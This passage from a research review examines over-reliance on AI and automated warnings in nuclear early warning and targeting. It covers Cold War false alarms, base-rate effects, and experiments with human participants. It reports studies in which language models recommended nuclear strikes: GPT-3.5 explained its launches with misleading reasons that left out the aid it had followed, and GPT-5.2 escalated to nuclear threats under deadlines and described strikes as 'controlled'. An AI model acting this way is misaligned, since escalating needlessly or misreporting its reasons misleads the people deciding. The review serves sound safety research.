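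The officers also had much practice with false alarms. In the 18 months to June 1980, they held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, or about two a week. NORAD staff told the senators that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. Anyone with this experience would start by assuming that a warning was false. People using a new decision aid in experiments usually start by assuming that it is right, because the experimenters have told them it is accurate or they have seen it get most answers right.

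That experience would be dangerous in a real attack. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data like June's. A record of false alarms can't show whether they could, because it contains no real attacks for them to miss. The officers may have been good at telling false warnings from true ones, or just reluctant to believe any warning.

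Brown credited the officers' good judgment, and their training probably taught them to compare the screens with the sensors. But no untrained group faced the same alarms, so the records don't show how much the training contributed apart from the equipment that made the comparison possible. The senators were unsure whether the training struck the right balance between following checklists and using judgment.

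The effect of low tension is harder to assess. The National Security Archive notes that a surprise attack outside a crisis was unlikely, which made it easier to doubt what the screens showed. Relations were already poor in 1979 and 1980, but American and Soviet forces were not confronting each other as they had over Cuba in 1962. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that serious political tension could have made officials jumpier and led them to launch bombers or worse, but the alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not test this.

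Sagan also raises the possibility that a false alarm could coincide with a Soviet missile test. The training launches of March 1980 came about four months after the simulated attack and less than three months before the chip failed. If they had coincided with either false alarm, the satellites would have detected real launches while the screens showed hundreds of missiles, and the officers would have had to reject the warning without their most useful evidence against it. The officers handled the evidence well, but they were also lucky that no launches coincided with the false alarms.

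All these explanations concern duty officers, who decided whether to believe a warning and whom to tell. No president had to decide whether to retaliate, so the alarms do not show whether a president would defer to a warning that his officers had failed to dismiss.

### What the record leaves out

Researchers can study these cases partly because they ended well. If a false alarm had led to nuclear war, few people would be left to study it as an example of over-reliance on technology. Whether the officers were very reliable or only lucky, researchers today would therefore find that officers had caught every serious false alarm.

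The number of serious alarms is also small. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists five that led to threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980. The senators count four, leaving out 6 June, and the White House memo supports their count. Even if each of five alarms had carried a 10% risk of a mistaken launch, there would have been a 59% chance that all five ended safely.

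Survivorship bias is less severe for smaller failures because they leave survivors and documents. The record includes fighters that took off unnecessarily, a command aircraft launched under a procedure meant to calm the situation, and a software fix that failed within days. We can also learn from it how the officers caught the errors, but not how often officers in their position would miss them.

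Many other incidents are missing from the record or came to light late. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by equipment failures. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until Brown's memo was declassified, and false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis stayed almost unknown for many years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases, on successive days in March 1980, in which equipment passed on test data as real. Staff recognized both errors immediately, and no forces reacted. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures continued after 1980 without leading to alerts.

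The gaps could bias the record in either direction, because secrecy may hide alarms that officers handled badly as well as many that they dismissed in seconds. The surviving accounts come largely from officials who wanted to show that the system worked, and Brown proposed fixing the faults "with a minimum of publicity". Even the cause of the November alarm is uncertain. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

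Records of the 147 conferences would be better evidence than the famous cases, because officials held the conferences before anyone knew how they would end. Researchers could use the records to find out how often the officers at first believed a false warning, how long they took to change their minds, and whether they took longer without a second sensor. The records could not show what happens when nobody catches the error, which researchers can study safely only in simulations, including some modelled on Petrov's position.

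## Simulated nuclear crises with an AI adviser

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes an experiment that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. An AI decision aid warned them of a nuclear attack, while the other data gave little reason to expect one. The experiment was an undergraduate thesis that Tao had not published in a journal when writing the summary, so it deserves less weight than most of the experiments described so far. But it directly measured how often people chose to use nuclear weapons on bad advice.

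### A warning the data did not support

Participants read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

One group saw only the 25 indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment based on the same indicators, supposedly from a language model trained on military data. Tao had manipulated these assessments. One of these two groups saw reasonable assessments in all four practice crises, while the other once saw a low-risk crisis rated as very dangerous. In the fifth crisis, the indicators were not alarming, but the assessment put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended striking first.

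| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 3 of 34 | 8.8 |
| Aid that had been reliable | 11 of 35 | 31.4 |
| Aid that had failed once | 4 of 44 | 9.1 |

(Tao's summary gives only the percentages. The counts are whole numbers that fit them and add up to 113.)

Participants could see all the information behind the aid's assessment, so those who followed it could have recognized that it was wrong. Judging by the group without an aid, about three of the 11 would have launched anyway. If the aid made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of a gap this large between the first two groups (Fisher's exact test). The true increase in the launch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

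People's own estimates of the risk predicted their decisions well, and they tended to launch once their estimate passed about 61%. The aid's figure was 67%, just above that threshold, so someone who adopted it would probably have launched even without the recommendation. The experiment therefore can't show whether people followed the recommendation or came to believe that an attack was likely. If their beliefs changed, removing recommendations from the display would have little effect.

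The study cannot show whether time pressure contributed, because everyone had the same time limit. Tao also acknowledges that no group received the same assessment from a human analyst, so people may have deferred because the advice was stated confidently, not because it came from a machine.

The participants' task also differed from Petrov's, because they had to decide whether to start a nuclear war, while he had to decide whether to pass on a report of missiles already in flight. About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise. Officers might do better, since West Point cadets in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did. But Tao points out that someone who has seen an aid work well for years might trust it more than someone who has seen it work four times.

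The group that had seen the aid fail launched about as often as the group without an aid, and Tao suggests showing operators such failures in training. This looks more effective than the training in Skitka's experiment, which reduced commission errors by only a third. However, the group that had seen the failure had a worse aid, which had been wrong in one of four crises, so they had good reason to trust it less. The failure they saw also closely resembled the one in the test. Because the only warning in the test was wrong, someone who had learned to ignore every warning would have passed.

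### Language models given the same warning

Tao gave the same crises to two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and ran each ten times per condition. Without an aid, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the aid that had been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. The GPT-4 result is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap of at least four runs in ten about 9% of the time.

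In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 explained its decision by describing the indicators as high-risk and didn't mention the aid. Its explanations resemble those of the pilots who justified shutting down an engine by citing fire indicators that had not been present. In both cases, someone who asked for the reasons would get a misleading answer and would have to check the indicators to discover this.

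These runs are relevant to human decisions because a warning centre might one day use several AI systems. If one model is given another's output and produces the same warning, an officer may mistake the two for independent warnings. Tao therefore recommends training the systems differently and running them separately.

### Specialists in a simulated crisis

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop with people closer to those who might advise a leader. The participants included strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, had groups of them work through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and discussion. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated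 misinformation and cyber disruption, and the third added automated warnings when bias might affect the decision.

Participants tended to take the AI's output as confirmation when it matched what their group already thought, and were more likely to set it aside than to investigate when it contradicted them. Participants expected leaders to behave the same way, except that leaders who were unsure of themselves might rely heavily on the system. The face-matching results support that exception.

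If this is right, a false warning is most dangerous when leaders already expect an attack. Tao's experiment would not show this, because its participants began each crisis with no history of their own.

The workshop is more useful for generating ideas than for measuring effects. Pogrebna and Paul report what participants said, but not how often they followed the AI. The groups always played the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain differences between rounds. Pogrebna and Paul also did not compare short and long decision times.

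### GPT-5.2 with and without deadlines

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, varied deadlines but used no human players. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Payne gave each option a score but did not show the scores to the models. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a limited nuclear strike on a military target 450, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn maximum. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side holding more territory won.

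| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the highest score reached in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Average score of all its actions | 78 | 200 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |
| Games won against other models | 0% | 75% |

The other two models hardly changed. Claude's average rose from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180.

Payne calls a score of 450 or more "tactical use", but two options above 450 are threats. One is a demand for surrender while targeting major cities (850), and the other is a final warning before a strategic strike (950). Payne's results by scenario imply that in four of GPT-5.2's eight deadline games, its most extreme choice was one of these threats. It may have used nuclear weapons earlier in those games, but the 100% figure does not show that it did.

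Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. Two of GPT-5.2's games also ended in all-out war, but only because of a rule Payne had included to imitate accidents, which occasionally replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen the final warning in one of these games and a series of tactical strikes in the other.

| Games in which the model reached each score (%) | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
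|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or more (nuclear signalling) | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| 450 or more ("tactical use") | 86 | 79 | 64 |
| 850 or more (strategic threats) | 64 | 29 | 36 |
| 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Press accounts have confused these levels. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* first says that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of the scenarios, then gives 95% as the share of games with nuclear signalling. It also attributes Gemini's 79% rate of tactical use to GPT-5.2. Payne's paper makes some of the confusion more likely, because it gives 95% both as the share of games in which the two sides signalled and as the share in which at least one side reached 450. Both figures could be correct, since each would mean 20 of the 21 games.

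### What the deadlines changed

The two sets of games differed in more than their deadlines. One deadline scenario told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitating meant annihilation. Another told them to consider all options because their regime faced destruction. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadlines from this content, but thinks the deadlines were the main cause.

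Some evidence supports his view. In a milder scenario about mining rights that expired after 15 turns, GPT-5.2 still reached 450 in one game and 725 in another. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back, but gives no figures for them. Running every scenario both with and without a deadline would settle the question.

The deadlines limited the number of turns but not the time GPT-5.2 had to work out each move, so even if they caused the change, this was not time pressure in the sense of the experiments on people. With a deadline, a player who was behind would soon run out of turns to recover. The rules also awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, so on the last turn a losing player could win only by escalating. A real leader would have to weigh that chance of winning against the destruction of her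 country, which the scoring largely left out.

Payne had no human players for comparison, so he could not tell whether people would have escalated as GPT-5.2 did. National security experts might not have, because in an experiment he cites by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), language models were significantly more aggressive than such experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

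### When the advice and the checking both get worse

Payne's games provide evidence about advisers, but they can't show whether a leader would follow GPT-5.2's recommendation. They also raise the possibility that the quality of advice changes when time is short. Experiments on people usually miss this problem because they shorten the time while keeping the quality of the advice the same.

Suppose an AI adviser wrongly recommends escalation in 2% of crises without a deadline and 20% of crises with one. Suppose also that a leader catches 80% of these wrong recommendations when she has ample time, but only 30% when she is hurried. She would then act on a wrong recommendation in 0.4% of crises without a deadline and 14% of crises with one, which is 35 times as often. The second figure would be 4% if the deadline made only the advice worse, and 1.4% if it made only her checking worse.

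Experience with the adviser might not prepare her for this. Officials would mostly get to know it in routine work and exercises, where its restrained advice might lead them to trust it. The other models made a similar error in Payne's games. Late in one game, Claude was well ahead and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

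The wording of the advice might not alert her either. GPT-5.2 described the tactical strikes that turned into all-out war as "controlled" and "strictly limited". Payne recommends testing models with and without deadlines, which would at least show developers whether a deadline changes the advice. He also warns that newer models may behave differently from these three.

### Is a human in the decision enough?

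Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They disagree about how much protection that gives if AI has shaped what the person knows.

NTI (2025), a nuclear security organization, reports concern among its science advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI can make the information behind a decision less reliable. Shanahan, a retired general, worries about automation bias and about AI use that leaders don't know about. Even if governments keep AI out of nuclear command, intelligence staff may use it in reports that eventually reach a president. He wants these staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a theoretical conference paper, argues that AI advice may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions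 and making uncertain situations look certain.

One could reply that weak protection is still worth having and that procedure can strengthen it. In Tao's experiment, 24 of the 35 people with the previously reliable aid did not launch. If a launch required three such people to agree, and each decided independently, the launch rate would fall from 31% to about 3%. But people in a real command centre would not decide independently. Participants in the workshop described by Pogrebna and Paul said that confident speakers dominated and that it was socially difficult to reopen a consensus.

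Some of those participants had begun the workshop confident that the safeguards in nuclear command would prevent a miscalculation. Pogrebna and Paul treat this confidence as a bias, an illusion of control. That seems hasty, because a well-designed procedure can prevent a miscalculation. After the false alarms of 1980, for example, commanders needed confirmation from the sensors before moving forces. A safeguard's effectiveness depends on whether it makes people consult evidence that the AI did not produce.

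Others argue that AI could make nuclear war less likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre think it could do so by improving early warning and helping nuclear forces survive a first strike, provided that designers allow for the limits of both people and machines. Peters (2026) argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the Pentagon should use language models to understand how crises might escalate. Payne also sees value in such simulations if researchers first establish where models reason differently from people. His results are a reason for caution, because a model's forecast of a crisis may depend on whether its prompt includes a deadline, which planners have time to check but a president in a crisis does not.

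*Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a Federation of American Scientists report, describes a workshop of 30 specialists and officials. Some participants thought AI could give leaders more time to decide. Others feared that faster analysis would lead people to decide faster and so speed up the conflict. Participants also noted that governments can create decision time in other, possibly less risky ways, such as changing their doctrine.

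If an aid assessed an alert in one minute instead of six, a president would gain five minutes to think. But officers use those minutes to check the warning against the sensors, which is how they caught several Cold War false alarms. The extra time is useful if the aid helps officers make this check faster, but if the aid replaces the check, the president spends that time considering a warning that nobody has verified.

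The Federation's report also recommends training people to think critically about AI under severe stress. The evidence modestly supports this. Tao's participants resisted a bad warning after seeing the aid fail, but they were not under severe stress. Participants in the Federation's workshop were less worried about AI when people could check its output and had time to do so. This is a sensible criterion, and most uses of AI in the last minutes before a launch decision don't meet it.

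### What governments have promised

The think tank CNAS (2023) reports that the United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a similar promise in a 2022 UN working paper, though Shanahan notes that it does not mention AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) connects that agreement with the fear that leaders will let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war.

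According to the Federation of American Scientists, four of the five major nuclear powers had made political statements of this kind by early 2025, but there was no agreement on what human control means in practice. The four are presumably those just named, which leaves out Russia. The Biden–Xi agreement is not binding. A draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included a pledge on nuclear weapons, but the final version doesn't mention them.

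The American and allied wording is broader than the Biden–Xi agreement because it covers the information behind a decision as well as the decision itself. As reported, none of these statements sets a minimum time for the person to decide, requires evidence independent of the AI, or requires anyone to tell leaders what part AI played. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) calls for "meaningful" human control, which is a higher standard but still needs details like these. Having a human in the loop did not prevent launches in Tao's experiment, where 11 people launched on the advice of the previously reliable aid.

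A promise to leave the final launch decision to a human might require very little if taken literally. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, a Soviet system from the Cold War that would monitor for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the country's leaders, it would pass the authority to launch to a junior official. The official would still have made the final decision, but almost everything they knew would have come from a machine.

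Governments may also have reasons to abandon their promises. CNAS warns that such commitments depend on time and circumstance. In a survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz, British members of parliament and the public found a Russian nuclear threat more credible when Russia had automated the launch, and were more willing to back down. The experiment concerned automatic launch, not advice, but it suggests a government could gain an advantage in a crisis by giving up human control, or by persuading an enemy that it had.

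## What the cases share and how far they transfer to war and nuclear command

Researchers cannot run an experiment in which a president faces a real warning that may be false. Claims about how leaders and officers will use AI in war therefore rest on evidence from students, pilots, doctors and cadets, and on a few well-documented incidents. *Devil on the Shoulder*, for example, bases its warning about nuclear escalation on psychological theory and on reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine. How far such evidence applies to war and nuclear command depends on whether the settings are alike in the factors that affect reliance on technology.

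### How the settings compare

The last column of the table gives the direction in which each difference from the laboratory should push reliance. These predictions are based on the experiments and on signal detection theory, and most are untested.

| | Typical experiment | Military targeting | Nuclear warning | Likely effect of the difference on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds to a minute | Partly similar: a minute or so in air defence, but commanders set the pace of bombing | Partly similar: minutes | More, if a check takes longer than the time left |
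| Frequency of real signals | Often half of cases | Varies: high on a good target list, low among approaching aircraft | Different: no nuclear attack so far | Less in quiet times, more in a crisis |
| Feedback on errors | None, or immediate | Often different: late or missing | Different: quick after a false alarm, none on real attacks | Targeting: more. Nuclear: less |
| Independent evidence | Often on the screen | Often different: missing, or from the same database | Similar for duty officers: other sensors | Targeting: more. Nuclear: little change |
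| Expertise | Mostly students and volunteers | Different: trained staff | Different: trained officers, but a non-specialist president | Less for officers, unclear for a president |
| Team or individual | Mostly individuals | Different: a chain of command | Different: several command posts, then one president | Unclear: teams can compare evidence or copy one another |
| Cost of a false positive | Points or small sums | Different: civilian or friendly deaths | Different: possibly nuclear war | Less reliance on alarms |
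| Cost of a miss | Points or small sums | Different: an escaped target, or the crew's own deaths | Different: loss of leaders and weapons | More reliance on alarms |

Some of these differences may increase over-reliance on technology and others may reduce it, so laboratory results can't simply be scaled down by a fixed amount. Targeting and nuclear warning also differ from each other. A targeting officer who rarely learns of her mistakes and has only one database to consult might over-rely more than a student in an experiment. A warning officer with several sensors and a long history of false alarms might over-rely less, but a president may have neither the sensors nor the practice with false alarms.

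War can also make identification harder. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people may then depend on an aid more because they find the task difficult, or depend on it less because they notice it making more errors.

### The same alarm at three base rates

The frequency of real signals, or base rate, has the largest effect on what an alarm means. Suppose an aid detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet cases. An alarm is then 990 times as likely in an attack as in a quiet case (99% divided by 0.1%), so

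odds of an attack after an alarm = 990 × odds before it

The table applies this to 10 million cases.

| Share of cases that are real attacks | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in many experiments | 4,950,000 | 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100, in a crisis | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000, in quiet times | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |

The aid is equally good in every row. In quiet times it classifies 99.9% of cases correctly, but 99% of its alarms are false. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, warns about this problem with rare events and recommends reporting the share of alerts that are correct.

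Someone who learned to use the aid where half the cases were real would have good reason to act on every alarm. If she kept that habit in quiet times, she would be wrong 99 times in 100. An officer who had spent years dismissing false alarms would have the opposite problem in a crisis, when ten alarms in eleven would be real. Both would be making mistakes because they followed a rule that used to work, not because they had become careless.

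Officers may not learn from experience when to change the rule. NORAD held 147 threat evaluations in 18 months, and none involved a real attack. Even if one evaluation in 50 had involved a real attack on average, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in 147.

An alarm is more believable in a crisis because an attack was already more likely before it sounded. Officers are right to take this into account, but only as far as the danger has really risen. If they think that 1 case in 100 is a real attack when the true figure is 1 in 10,000, they will put the chance of an attack after an alarm at 91% when it is really 9%. Pogrebna and Paul list worst-case thinking and a fixed belief in the enemy's bad faith among the biases that matter in nuclear crises, and either could cause this mistake.

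The aid may also make more errors in a crisis, for instance because military movements are unusual. If 1 case in 100 was real and the aid's false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, only about half of its alarms would be correct.

Independent sensors help at any base rate, but they provide less reassurance in a crisis. Suppose a second, equally accurate sensor detects nothing, and its errors are unrelated to the aid's. This lowers the chance of an attack from 1% to about 1 in 10,000 in quiet times, and from 91% to 9% in the crisis. Even after making the right check and getting the right answer, an officer in the crisis could still have to report a 1-in-11 chance of a nuclear attack.

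What she should do then depends on the costs. If each alternative has only one kind of error, acting is better when

chance of attack / chance of no attack > cost of a false positive / cost of a miss

If a warning has a 1% chance of being real, acting on it makes sense only if missing a real attack would be about 100 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. Starting bombers' engines meets this condition far more easily than launching nuclear weapons does.

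Hospitals provide a real example of the base-rate effect. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that around 40–50% of an AI's alerts for bleeding in the brain are false among unselected emergency patients. The alerts are more likely to be correct in high-risk groups, where 35–37% of patients have a bleed. Doctors can use past patients to estimate how common bleeds are in each group, but there is no comparable record for estimating the likelihood of a nuclear attack.

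### What people do when targets are rare

Research on visual search shows that people do respond to base rates, even when this makes them miss things that matter. Laboratory searches traditionally have a target in half or all of the images, while breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images had one, and 30% when only 1% did.

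*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less ready to report one, with a shift in criterion of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Searchers also look at fewer objects when targets are rare (*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*), so part of the problem is that they stop looking sooner.

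Search habits formed at one base rate can carry over to another. In a further experiment, Wolfe and colleagues put short runs of frequent targets, with feedback, among long runs of rare targets without feedback. People found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this was the only one of seven methods the team tried that improved detection, and that having two people search together did not.

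Military exercises could have a similar effect if nearly every exercise contains an attack. Crews might become more likely to mistake ordinary traffic for an attack, which would fit the British inquiry's criticism of Patriot training. They might also be better prepared for a real attack. The search experiments suggest that it is hard to gain this preparedness without also causing more false alarms.

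In the meta-analysis, telling people after every image whether they were right also increased the shift in criterion by about one standard deviation. Officers in a warning centre get similar feedback, because they soon learn when an alarm was false. This probably makes them more reluctant to believe later alarms.

Targeting officers often get no such feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people without feedback widened a category as examples of it became rarer. An officer might start to accept weaker evidence that someone is a militant as clear cases become rarer. But this is speculative, because in search tasks a lack of feedback has mostly just removed people's reluctance to report targets, without making them too ready to report them.

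The size of the rare-target effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Few experiments used targets rarer than 1 in 100, let alone 1 in 100,000. Short time limits made no significant difference to the shift, but the tasks with short limits may also have been simpler.

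Most of these people were also searching for targets themselves, not deciding whether to believe an aid. Hospital alarms provide some evidence about that decision. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* reports that 80–99% of clinical alarms are false and that staff learn to ignore them as a result. Designers accept many false alarms in order to miss as few emergencies as possible, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains. According to *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, prescribing alerts are right only 20–40% of the time, which may help explain why clinicians so often override them.

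But people don't always notice how an aid tends to fail. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on automated target recognition, people trusted a system with many false alarms as much as one with few when overall reliability was the same. Telling an officer only that her aid is "99.9% accurate" would leave out how it tends to fail, which is what she most needs to know.

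### Whether students and the public predict experts and leaders

Political scientists have often run the same experiment on the public and on elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Kertzer (2022) compared the two groups' responses to 162 treatments from these paired experiments and found reliable differences for only 19 of them, or 12%. This seems to support using ordinary volunteers as stand-ins for leaders.

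In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) confirmed Kertzer's result but found that most of the treatments had no reliable effect on either group. This weakens the result, because two groups that don't respond to a treatment will look alike. After removing unsuitable treatments and combining similar ones, they found only 28 that reliably affected the public and 30 that reliably affected elites. The groups differed on 43% of the treatments that affected the public and 63% of those that affected elites.

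Those percentages probably exaggerate the difference. Elite samples are often small, so an effect on elites has to look large to count as reliable. Selecting only those large effects tends to make elites and the public look more different than they are. Guntermann and Lenz also found that elites and the public gave similar answers without any treatment (a correlation of 0.87). In five experiments by Bram, a political scientist, politicians and the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

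These experiments give some reason to think that a president will share ordinary people's habits of judgment. But they studied political choices, not whether people believe a machine, so they can't be used to estimate how often people over-rely on one.

Evidence on professionals doing their own work is more relevant. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how far their criterion shifted. Expertise may improve detection without removing the effect of rarity.

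Experts can also defer to bad advice without being rushed. Stein describes a randomized study in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases, without the time pressure of ordinary clinical work. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points.

The West Point cadets may have done better than the public partly because they were skilled at the task, and a president would have no such skill in reading sensor data. In that respect, the mostly non-expert participants in Tao's nuclear experiment may resemble a president more than duty officers do. Unlike those participants, a president would have advisers, but participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop pointed out that hierarchy can keep those advisers from voicing disagreement.

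Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that, through testing, doctrine and training, armed forces can control how their members use machines to a degree that civilian employers often cannot. The US Navy, for example, tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer handles the launch more safely. An experiment on individuals' choices would not predict that behaviour. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to test what happens when procedures call for more trust in an AI than its accuracy justifies.

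### Whether extreme stakes make people vigilant or deferential

Experiments cannot reproduce a leader's fear of causing millions of deaths, and those with much lower stakes have found both vigilance and deference.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found that people were more vigilant on a high-risk drive. In the study, 40 people rode in a simulated self-driving car. On the high-risk drive, they trusted the car less, watched the road more and took over the steering more often. That drive had heavy rain and put half of the participants' pay at risk, but the car also swerved slightly towards the lane markings. People may have taken over because the car was driving badly, not because the stakes were higher. The high-risk drive also always came after the low-risk one.

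Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found more deference. His 52 participants looked for signs of disease in pictures of invented creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 pictures. He told some participants that the disease was life-threatening and offered them a £4.50 bonus for high accuracy. He told the others that it was mild and offered them £1.50.

With the AI's help, people in the high-stakes group took longer over their diagnoses but made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the median participant kept her own answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group (*p* = 0.054). Johnson had preregistered a prediction that higher stakes would reduce over-reliance. However, the two groups rated the task equally important, so it isn't clear that the high-stakes group felt much more was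 at stake.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found that people asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake, which adds some evidence that people are more vigilant when the stakes are higher. But someone whose screen automatically displays an alarm can't choose whether to ask for it.

Higher stakes may make people use whichever source they trust more, which would reconcile these findings. Drivers can take the wheel and are used to doing so. Johnson's participants had a difficult, unfamiliar task and no sure way to check their answers. If this is right, a duty officer with reliable sensor readings might become more vigilant as the stakes rise, while a president who can't assess the warning might defer to it more. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this explanation.

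In war, a miss and a false positive can both kill, so high stakes give people reason to raise an alarm and reason to hold back. The driving and diagnosis experiments did not vary the consequences of these two errors separately. Search experiments with rewards come closer to doing so. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people detect them, but rarity affected performance more than reward did. High stakes may therefore not fully offset the effect of years without an attack, although no experiment has offered a reward comparable to preventing a nuclear attack.

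### Which claims carry over

The grades in this table apply to each claim about war or nuclear command, not to the experiments behind it.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officers with less time to check evidence make worse decisions, unless a good aid makes up for it | Well supported | Pilots and novices both did worse when hurried, and officers also need time to check |
| Quick access to independent evidence helps officers reject false warnings | Well supported | It happened repeatedly in real warning centres, though the number of serious alarms is small |
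| An alarm deserves more belief in a real crisis | Well supported | It follows from probability theory, provided that the danger has risen and the aid still works as well |
| Time pressure makes officers rely more on aids | Plausible | Several experiments found this, but luggage screeners showed no sign of it |
| Time pressure makes officers follow more wrong advice | Plausible | One online experiment found this with checkable puzzles, but pathologists did not abandon correct estimates more often |
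| Busy operators miss threats that an aid fails to flag | Plausible | Extra tasks had this effect in a flight simulation, but nobody has measured it in combat |
| Long quiet periods make officers slower to believe a real attack | Plausible | Rare targets have a large effect even on professionals, but mostly in tasks without an aid |
| Military training protects officers from wrong advice | Plausible | Cadets did better than the public, but skill and effort could explain this |
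| Fear makes commanders defer to machines | Untested | The main experiments used mild anxiety and human advisers |
| Extreme stakes make leaders more vigilant, or more deferential | Untested | Small stakes have produced both reactions |
| A president would follow a wrong AI warning that officers had failed to dismiss | Untested | The closest experiment used mostly non-experts in an imaginary crisis, without advisers |
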